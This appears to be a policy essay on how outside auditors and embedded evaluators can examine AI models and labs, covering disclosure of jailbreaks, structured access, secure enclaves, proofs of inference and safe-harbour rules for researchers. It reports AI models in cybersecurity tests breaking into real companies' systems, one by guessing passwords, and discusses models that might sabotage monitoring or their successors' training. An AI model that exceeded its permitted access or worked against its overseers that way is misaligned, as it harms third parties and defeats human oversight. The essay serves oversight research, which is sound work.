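|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Publish it, as with encryption methods | Share it with selected defenders |
| **Helps defenders little** | Publishing it makes little difference | Keep it secret, as with troop movements |

A jailbreak that the developer hasn't yet fixed belongs in the top right because both auditors and attackers need to know about it. Controlled access is meant to share such information only with auditors.

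Swire also argues that a hidden defence loses its value when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Chatbot users can do all of this, so secrecy is weak protection for anything that repeated queries reveal, such as which wordings a filter blocks. Secrecy works better when attackers learn little from each attempt. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) cites surveillance as a case where Swire thinks secrecy helps a great deal. By the same logic, a developer has more reason to hide the rules of its silent misuse monitoring than the rules of a filter that visibly refuses requests.

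Developers may also keep secrets for commercial reasons. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes secrecy meant to stop attackers from secrecy meant to beat competitors. A developer that refuses to show an auditor its training data may be protecting a trade secret rather than its users, in which case a confidentiality agreement may be enough. Some leaks would also do attackers little good. In the image-classifier games, knowing whether the target was defended gained attackers about a percentage point at most.

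### Why a model's weaknesses are hard to repair

People who argue for disclosing software flaws assume that someone will fix them. A programmer can usually trace a flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them. But when a chatbot answers a disguised request for help making a weapon, the behaviour comes from billions of weights, and developers can't yet reliably remove it without affecting other behaviours. They usually train the model to refuse similar requests or add a filter, though a reworded request may still get through.

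Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 with a new filter that stopped almost every attempt to use Amazon's technique. Unlike a software patch that removes a flaw, the filter left the underlying flaw in place, so an attacker whom monitoring didn't catch could keep retrying until an attempt got through.

Developers of hosted chatbots can change a filter for every customer at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install its patch. Nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Because repairs to closed models are slow and partial, it makes sense to restrict who sees an unfixed jailbreak, but this is a poor reason to withhold a model's test records or a description of its training.

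### Leaks through testers and partners

Two events in 2026 show what can go wrong when developers involve outside companies, though neither is a clear case of an auditor informing attackers.

The first involved Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of unreleased models. According to OpenAI, its models had instructions to find hidden information in a simulated network, and Irregular told them they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access anyway. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

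Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of outside organisations. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, in one case by guessing passwords. According to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular told the developers in late July and later confirmed that the breaches all four had disclosed were part of the same issue. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular denied that this was a "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of a sealed environment.

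The incidents harmed the organisations that the models broke into, but the published accounts don't describe attackers learning anything about the models' weaknesses. The incidents are therefore evidence of careless containment, not of the leak that the objection predicts. Excluding outside testers would not have removed the danger either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in a test run by OpenAI itself.

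Outside scrutiny also helped uncover one of the breaches. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the cases the company had found by July. Its search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed some transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic identified these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth breach among them, from January.

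The other event is closer to the objection. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. A bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), describes the programme as relying on secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls. But a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

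One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, Fortune (2026) reported. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Reuters and Fortune were both relaying Bloomberg's reporting, and Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

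If the report is right, the group gained the use of a restricted model, but not its weights or a list of its flaws. It got in through a contractor's access, and an auditor's account could be exploited in the same way. How much risk auditors add depends on how many others already have access. If each organisation with access has an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, the annual chance of at least one leak is 39.5% with 50 business partners and 41.3% with three auditors added. A developer that shares a model with 50 partners can hardly refuse three auditors the same access on security grounds. Security is a better reason to refuse them much deeper access than partners have, because a leak could then do more damage.

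### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a middle course between publishing a model for anyone to download and keeping it private. People use the model, usually through a cloud service, while the developer restricts what they can do with it and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Commercial chatbots now work roughly this way, but the restrictions that suit customers often exclude auditors.

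In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined what researchers would need from such a service. They reviewed influential safety studies, interviewed researchers, and found that limited access often held work back, but that needs varied greatly between fields. They recommend giving each project only the access it needs. The table applies this approach to five kinds of study.

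| Purpose of the study | What the interface provides | What the developer can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers about different groups of people | Many queries to a version that doesn't change | All internal information |
| Estimate how likely a rare harmful answer is | Token probabilities | Weights and internal activity |
| Find out what safety training changed | Versions from before and after the training | The training data and the weights |
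| Test whether the model still has dangerous knowledge | Retraining on the developer's servers | A downloadable copy of the retrained model |
| Look for internal signs of deception | Activity of selected layers | The weights and the other layers |

Auditors don't always know in advance what access they will need. An auditor who starts by querying the model and notices something strange may want to retrain it the next day. If each change of access takes a week to negotiate, a three-week audit will be over before the auditor can follow up many leads.

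### Research interfaces

The simplest way to provide structured access is an interface for approved researchers. The developer checks their identities and gives them accounts that expire when the audit ends. The researchers choose a named version of the model, switch its filters on or off, and receive probabilities or internal activity along with each answer. They may also submit a program that runs on the developer's servers and returns only its results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this last arrangement "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run any analysis on the model without copying its weights.

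With an unfiltered interface, auditors can test what the model itself can do and compare results with the filters on and off to measure how much the filters contribute. This is also the access an attacker would most like to steal. To make misuse harder, the developer can restrict the account to the auditor's own machines, limit its daily requests, and watch for unusual traffic.

The additional signals can reveal secrets. An interface that returns logits would make the attack by Carlini and colleagues possible again, but that risk seems acceptable when the only users are a few identified auditors.

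A research interface does not prove that the model behind it is the one customers use. The developer also sees every question the auditor sends, and could train its next model on those questions to get a better score. An auditor whose private test set has leaked this way has to write a new one.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in memory that the owner of the machine can't ordinarily read. This protected area, called a secure enclave, allows an auditor to test a model without either side showing its secrets to the other. An audit could proceed as follows:

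1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test, and on exactly what it may output. Both of them read its code.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the code.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
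4. The developer and the auditor check the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the model's weights and the auditor sends the test questions, encrypted so that only the program in the enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result, such as "the model complied with 12 of 400 requests", and deletes everything else.

The attestation shows that the agreed program ran in the enclave, but not that the questions were good or that the developer supplied the same weights it uses for customers. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

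Attestation is already available and takes far less computing time than a cryptographic proof. But on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the guarantee doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze. An auditor using an enclave in the developer's data centre has to trust the developer not to tamper with the hardware, and moving the enclave to the auditor's office exposes the developer's weights to the same risk. A data centre run by someone both sides trust would reduce the problem. Tlaie and Farrell prefer visits to the developer's premises but consider them not yet feasible.

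The agreed output can leak secrets too, although its size limits how much. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up 200 gigabytes. If the enclave released one megabyte a day, even a program designed to smuggle out the weights would take almost 550 years. A working jailbreak, however, may fit in a few kilobytes. Premise 5 therefore holds much better for a model's weights than for an audit's findings, which the auditor must be able to read and can lose like any other document.

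Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended searches. An auditor looking for jailbreaks reads each answer to decide what to try next, so the enclave would have to release the answers. The developer could still keep its weights secret, and the auditor could still hide its questions from the developer.

### Cryptographic proofs

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on hardware can ask for a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer, and the auditor checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

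In symbols, let W be the weights and C the published commitment. For a prompt x and a reply y, the developer proves that it knows some W for which

Commit(W) = C and Model(W, x) = y

The auditor sees C, x, y and the proof, but not W. A sound proof system makes it practically impossible to produce a valid proof of a false statement. A zero-knowledge system also ensures that the proof reveals nothing about W beyond the truth of the statement.

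#### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Such a proof would be useless if checking it took as much work as running the model. Random checks can avoid this. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and a simple method for checking one multiplication illustrates the idea.

Suppose a provider multiplies two tables, A and B, and reports the result Y, with an error in the last entry:

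| | A | B | Correct result | Reported result Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 | 19, 22 |
| Row 2 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 | 43, 51 |

After the provider reports Y, the checker picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 1). Multiplying B by r gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by that gives (41, 93). Multiplying Y by r gives (41, 94). The results differ, so Y is wrong. An unlucky choice such as (1, 0) would have missed the error, because it multiplies the second column by zero. If the checker picks each number at random from a million possibilities, the chance of missing an error is at most one in a million.

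For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. This simple version requires the checker to see A, which in a language model would contain secret weights. Systems for proving a model's answers use more complex random checks that work with the commitment instead of A.

#### Anthropic's FlashProve

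Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

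In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that is much faster on the same model. It saves work by proving requests in batches after the model has answered, and by processing only the roughly 17 billion parameters the model uses for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) give the following figures for one H100 chip.

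| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for every 16 million requests or so |
| Prove a batch of 24 requests | Just under 4 minutes, or about 110 tokens a second |
| Send the proof for one request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing time as producing it, so no provider is likely to prove every answer. An auditor could instead ask for proofs of a random sample. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of those requests. If each proof took 72 times as much computing time as the answer, proving one request in every 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's computing bill. The provider must not know in advance which requests the auditor will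 pick. This is possible because FlashProve can prove an answer after it has been produced.

FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, too few for a long document or most programming tasks. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". Its team used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the method's main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. An auditor who relied on the software would need someone to check that they do.

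Verification takes less computation when the guarantees are weaker. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that was about 15 times as fast as the best full proof available at the time, measured on a model with 7 billion parameters. The method resists many kinds of cheating, but its guarantees are weaker than those of a full proof. It may be enough for a customer who suspects a reseller of cutting costs, but an auditor investigating deliberate fraud has more reason to use a full proof.

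#### What a valid proof leaves open

This kind of proof would solve the problem of falsified answers that Goyal and colleagues studied. It covers the input as well as the output, so the auditor could immediately reject a response to a different input.

But a proof that a certain model gave an answer is not evidence that the answer is true or that the model is safe. An answer explaining how to make a nerve agent can come with a valid proof. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover the filters, router or monitoring around them. AISI could not have used a fingerprint of GPT-5.5's weights to check whether OpenAI's repaired safeguards worked. A developer could also commit to its filters, since many of them are models too, but the ordinary software that connects the parts would need a separate check.

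The most practical use for auditors may be to print the tested model's fingerprint on the certificate. A hospital could then ask its chatbot provider for occasional proofs and compare the fingerprints. If they matched, the hospital would know that the audited weights had produced those answers. If the provider had updated the model, the fingerprints would differ. The hospital would then know to ask for a new audit, but it wouldn't know whether the update had made the model better or worse.

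## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

Enclaves and proofs only work for questions that someone has turned into a calculation. An auditor who wants to know why staff missed a warning, or whether a monitoring system covers every internal use of a model, has to read documents and talk to people. Some developers now let embedded evaluators do this. These evaluators work for an outside organisation but use the developer's offices and internal tools, with access close to an employee's. This is a harder test of premise 5 than a research interface, whose output the developer can restrict, because the developer can't delete what an evaluator has learned.

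Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

Outside evaluators have wanted firmer terms for years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a forum post about METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI, calls that work "informal" and asks for formal arrangements with commitments on access.

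### The bank examiner model

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and proposed that every leading AI company do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

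Amodei cited banking as a precedent. The largest American banks have government examiners who work on their premises, read internal records and question staff. A bank can't legally send them away, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. Their findings are mostly confidential, so customers have to trust the regulator to act on them.

Unlike bank examiners, embedded AI evaluators can't order a developer to do anything, but they can publish. Publication is their main source of influence, so the developer's power to edit what they publish matters more than it would for an examiner.

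### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this access. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Further terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. On who could end METR's access, the table relies on a critic, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

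| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Payment | None for METR's first published assessment, apart from free model use | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace |
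| Who can end it | Anthropic, according to Gyges | The pilots expire unless both sides extend them |
| Who may publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the company can hold back | Sensitive information in categories set in advance | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for delays |

Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. It also works with Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

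OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

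Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is doing useful work as a specialist helping OpenAI improve its models, but buyers of those models probably shouldn't treat that work as an audit.

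#### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers see a large gap between the programme and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots." Transluce warns that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

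OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

The rules on conversations could significantly affect what Apollo Research can report. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo Research can publish this only after establishing it independently or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they could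 also deter employees from reporting problems discreetly.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain such limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the deal. Transluce has a similar right. During its six weeks, it can request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. It will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators used the same format, a buyer could compare the terms behind different reports without reading the contracts.

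### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its first results, which were about how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards against them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is about 27 person-weeks, whereas the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work began a month before Amodei's pledge, so it tests deep access more than the exact terms announced in October.

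*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try unreleased models itself, so it relied on records and on what Anthropic's researchers told it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They based this partly on a composite of many benchmarks.

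| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add together, then without AI the rate would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

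#### What inside access added

Someone who studies only released models can mistake a lasting change for a single jump, because each release is just one data point. Unreleased models fill some of the gaps. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including them raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made it much harder to argue that one unusually strong model explained the trend.

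Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

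The public statement was defensible, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference matters because Anthropic ties its precautions to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that judgement.

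This supports premise 4, but for a question about Anthropic itself. METR learned how fast the company was moving, which is different from how easily a customer could misuse Claude.

### A well-informed evaluator and a poorly informed public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

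METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). It now knew more of what the developer knew, but much of that information was unavailable to everyone else. AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That sentence does not mention that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks, that it could be much too high or too low, or that much of the best evidence was secret.

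Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that publishing the details could hurt Anthropic's business and help its rivals speed up. That is partly a safety argument, since a faster race could leave less time for precautions. But the redactions also keep information from rivals, which Swire distinguishes from keeping it from attackers. A chart of Anthropic's training efficiency might help a rival developer a lot but would be of little use to someone trying to jailbreak Claude.

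How much Anthropic can redact is also a concern. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment. The October arrangement, as EconoTimes describes it, limits redactions to categories set in advance. But Anthropic still decides whether a given fact falls into one of them, so the practical difference may be small.

#### Checking evidence that the public can't see

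A developer could show the full version to someone other than the evaluator. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring it disputes over access or redactions. The committee's members could see whether OpenAI had cut something merely because it was embarrassing, though a sceptical customer may not consider a committee of OpenAI's own foundation an outside check. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would show the evidence to people the company did not choose.

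Better access doesn't guarantee sound methods either. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, argued in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Repeating a test may also require a model's weights. Solaiman's point applies strongly to METR's assessment, since other teams can't see the inputs and so can't rerun the analysis. The conclusion may well be right, but for now METR's reputation is the best reason to believe it.

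### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

Gyges, writing in mid-September, rejects the comparison with banking altogether. He argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it were bound by accountants' independence rules.

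METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, and it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. An organisation with that much funding can more easily risk losing a developer's goodwill than a small consultancy can. But METR still needs developers to give it access, and funding doesn't remove friendships with their staff.

The November reports, which appeared after Gyges wrote, are better evidence of independence. METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and that its August wording was less informative than it could have been. A captured evaluator could easily have avoided both statements. One critical assessment can't show how METR would behave if a finding threatened a major release, but it counts against the claim that METR's closeness to Anthropic makes criticism impossible.

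Gyges's objection about staff is stronger. Two and a half people needed eleven weeks for one question about one company. Six people could investigate a handful of such questions a year, so a developer's staff will always know many things that its embedded evaluators have not examined.

The objection about authority is also largely correct. METR can't demand a document, delay a release or stay after Anthropic asks it to leave. It can still have influence. NPR reports that its assessment prompted calls for new regulation. But that influence depends on other people choosing to act, whereas a bank regulator can issue a fine without public attention.

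METR's staff currently resemble resident bank examiners more in where they work than in the powers they have. Embedded evaluators would have much more in common with bank examiners if a law guaranteed their funding, access and independence. By 15 December, Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help with all three.

### Keeping what evaluators learn from attackers

Embedded evaluators collect information that would be valuable to an intruder inside the company, and perhaps to a misbehaving model. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and found several.

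Evaluators can also be targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing infrastructure. METR believes that neither exposed sensitive information, but the incidents show that outsiders are interested in what it holds.

Developers reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own premises and machines. Anthropic supplies METR's team with company equipment. OpenAI gives Transluce's staff devices to use on site and can reject proposed team members over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These precautions protect files fairly well. They can't stop an evaluator from remembering a weakness, but developers already face that risk with every employee who leaves for a competitor.

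Evaluators probably add little risk of a leak, as with auditors added to a long list of business partners. If six evaluators had the same access to records as 2,000 employees, and each person were equally likely to leak them, the evaluators would raise the expected number of leaks by 0.3%. The real increase could be larger, because evaluators ask for material from many departments and gather the worst of it in one report. It could also be smaller, because a developer may vet them more carefully than its own staff.

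Nothing in the published descriptions of these arrangements suggests that an embedded evaluator has informed attackers. The arrangements are too recent for that to be strong evidence, but premise 5 looks more plausible for six known people in a company's office than for accounts spread across outside contractors. The disadvantage so far has fallen on the public, because redactions meant mainly to keep information from rival developers also keep evidence from customers.

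### Whether these evaluators learn what attackers know

The announcements leave open how much embedded evaluators will learn about the safeguards of released products. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Its assessors will use "safeguards" mostly to mean measures that stop a model from acting against its developer. The safeguards against a chatbot subscriber who wants help with a cyberattack are different, mainly filters and misuse monitoring.

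| Assessment | Main question | Would it reveal how customers get past the filters? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much is AI speeding up AI development? | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Did a training run produce misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed? | Unlikely |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models covertly work against their developers, and could OpenAI detect it? | Unlikely |
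| Transluce at OpenAI | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar problems? | Only indirectly |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training? | Unlikely |

Transluce will publish only on released models, because its agreement bars it from publishing results on internal ones. It will study how well OpenAI measures a model's behaviour, but a chatbot can pass a good test for deception and still be easy to jailbreak. At Anthropic, SecureBio's expertise is more relevant to misuse by customers than METR's, but its access is more limited.

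The programmes are still worthwhile, because a model that sabotages its developer's monitoring could do far more harm than a single jailbreak, and ordinary users have almost no way to find out about it. An embedded evaluator can know much more about such sabotage than an outside attacker. But a hospital that asks whether patients could trick its chatbot into giving dangerous advice would get little help from any of these reports. A supplier could mislead the hospital by answering that question with a mention of the independent experts working inside the company.

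METR's access at Anthropic seems broad enough to investigate the hospital's question if someone assigned it. An evaluator with the tools of an internal risk team could ask for every jailbreak Anthropic has confirmed since a product's launch, check which ones its staff already knew about on launch day, and measure how long each took to fix. That record would show how much the company's own testing had missed, except for any jailbreaks that their discoverers had kept to themselves.

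## How outsiders' findings reach auditors

An outsider who finds a jailbreak could report it, and auditors could then test for it. This would give auditors some of what attackers know without deeper access to the model, but only if honest outsiders are free to look for flaws and their reports reach the auditors.

### Rules that deter honest testers

The terms of service for most leading AI products forbid jailbreaking and similar tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had exposed visual plagiarism. A suspended researcher may also lose access needed for unrelated projects.

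Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A 2021 Supreme Court decision may have narrowed the first law, but NTIA noted that it had not fully dispelled researchers' fears. OpenAI has since accused the New York Times of hacking, over tests the newspaper ran on OpenAI's models before suing for copyright infringement.

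These rules do much less to deter criminals. A fraudster who loses an account can open another under a false name, as the people who distilled Claude did thousands of times, and someone planning a cyberattack already risks prosecution. Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers choose to study milder attacks because they are unsure how companies will react, which may mean that honest researchers know least about the most dangerous attacks.

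The evidence that the rules deter testing comes mainly from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how much testing the rules have prevented. But the worry is widespread. More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter about legal risks, according to the Hacking Policy Council (2024).

### Protection from lawsuits and from suspension

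Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer two kinds of safe harbour. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In a technical safe harbour, the company tries not to penalise their accounts, offers an appeal if it does, and reinstates anyone it has suspended wrongly. A researcher with only one of these protections could still lose the account before finishing the work or be sued afterwards.

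In return, researchers would test only systems the company has opened to testing, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A criminal could pretend to be a researcher, but legal protection would depend on what the person had done, so someone who sold a jailbreak would not qualify. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because the company has to decide while suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

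They also object to companies deciding alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed in 2024. No company can promise immunity from criminal prosecution, so researchers who test whether a model produces illegal images would still need governments to protect them.

A safe harbour could help auditors directly by letting them keep testing the public product from ordinary accounts after a two-week contract ended, provided the contract didn't forbid it.

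#### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a study of whether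 a chatbot insults one ethnic group more than another may not count as security research.

In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official saying the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201." The Office had concluded that three common techniques do not by themselves violate the section: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around request limits. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an advocacy group, welcomes this reasoning.

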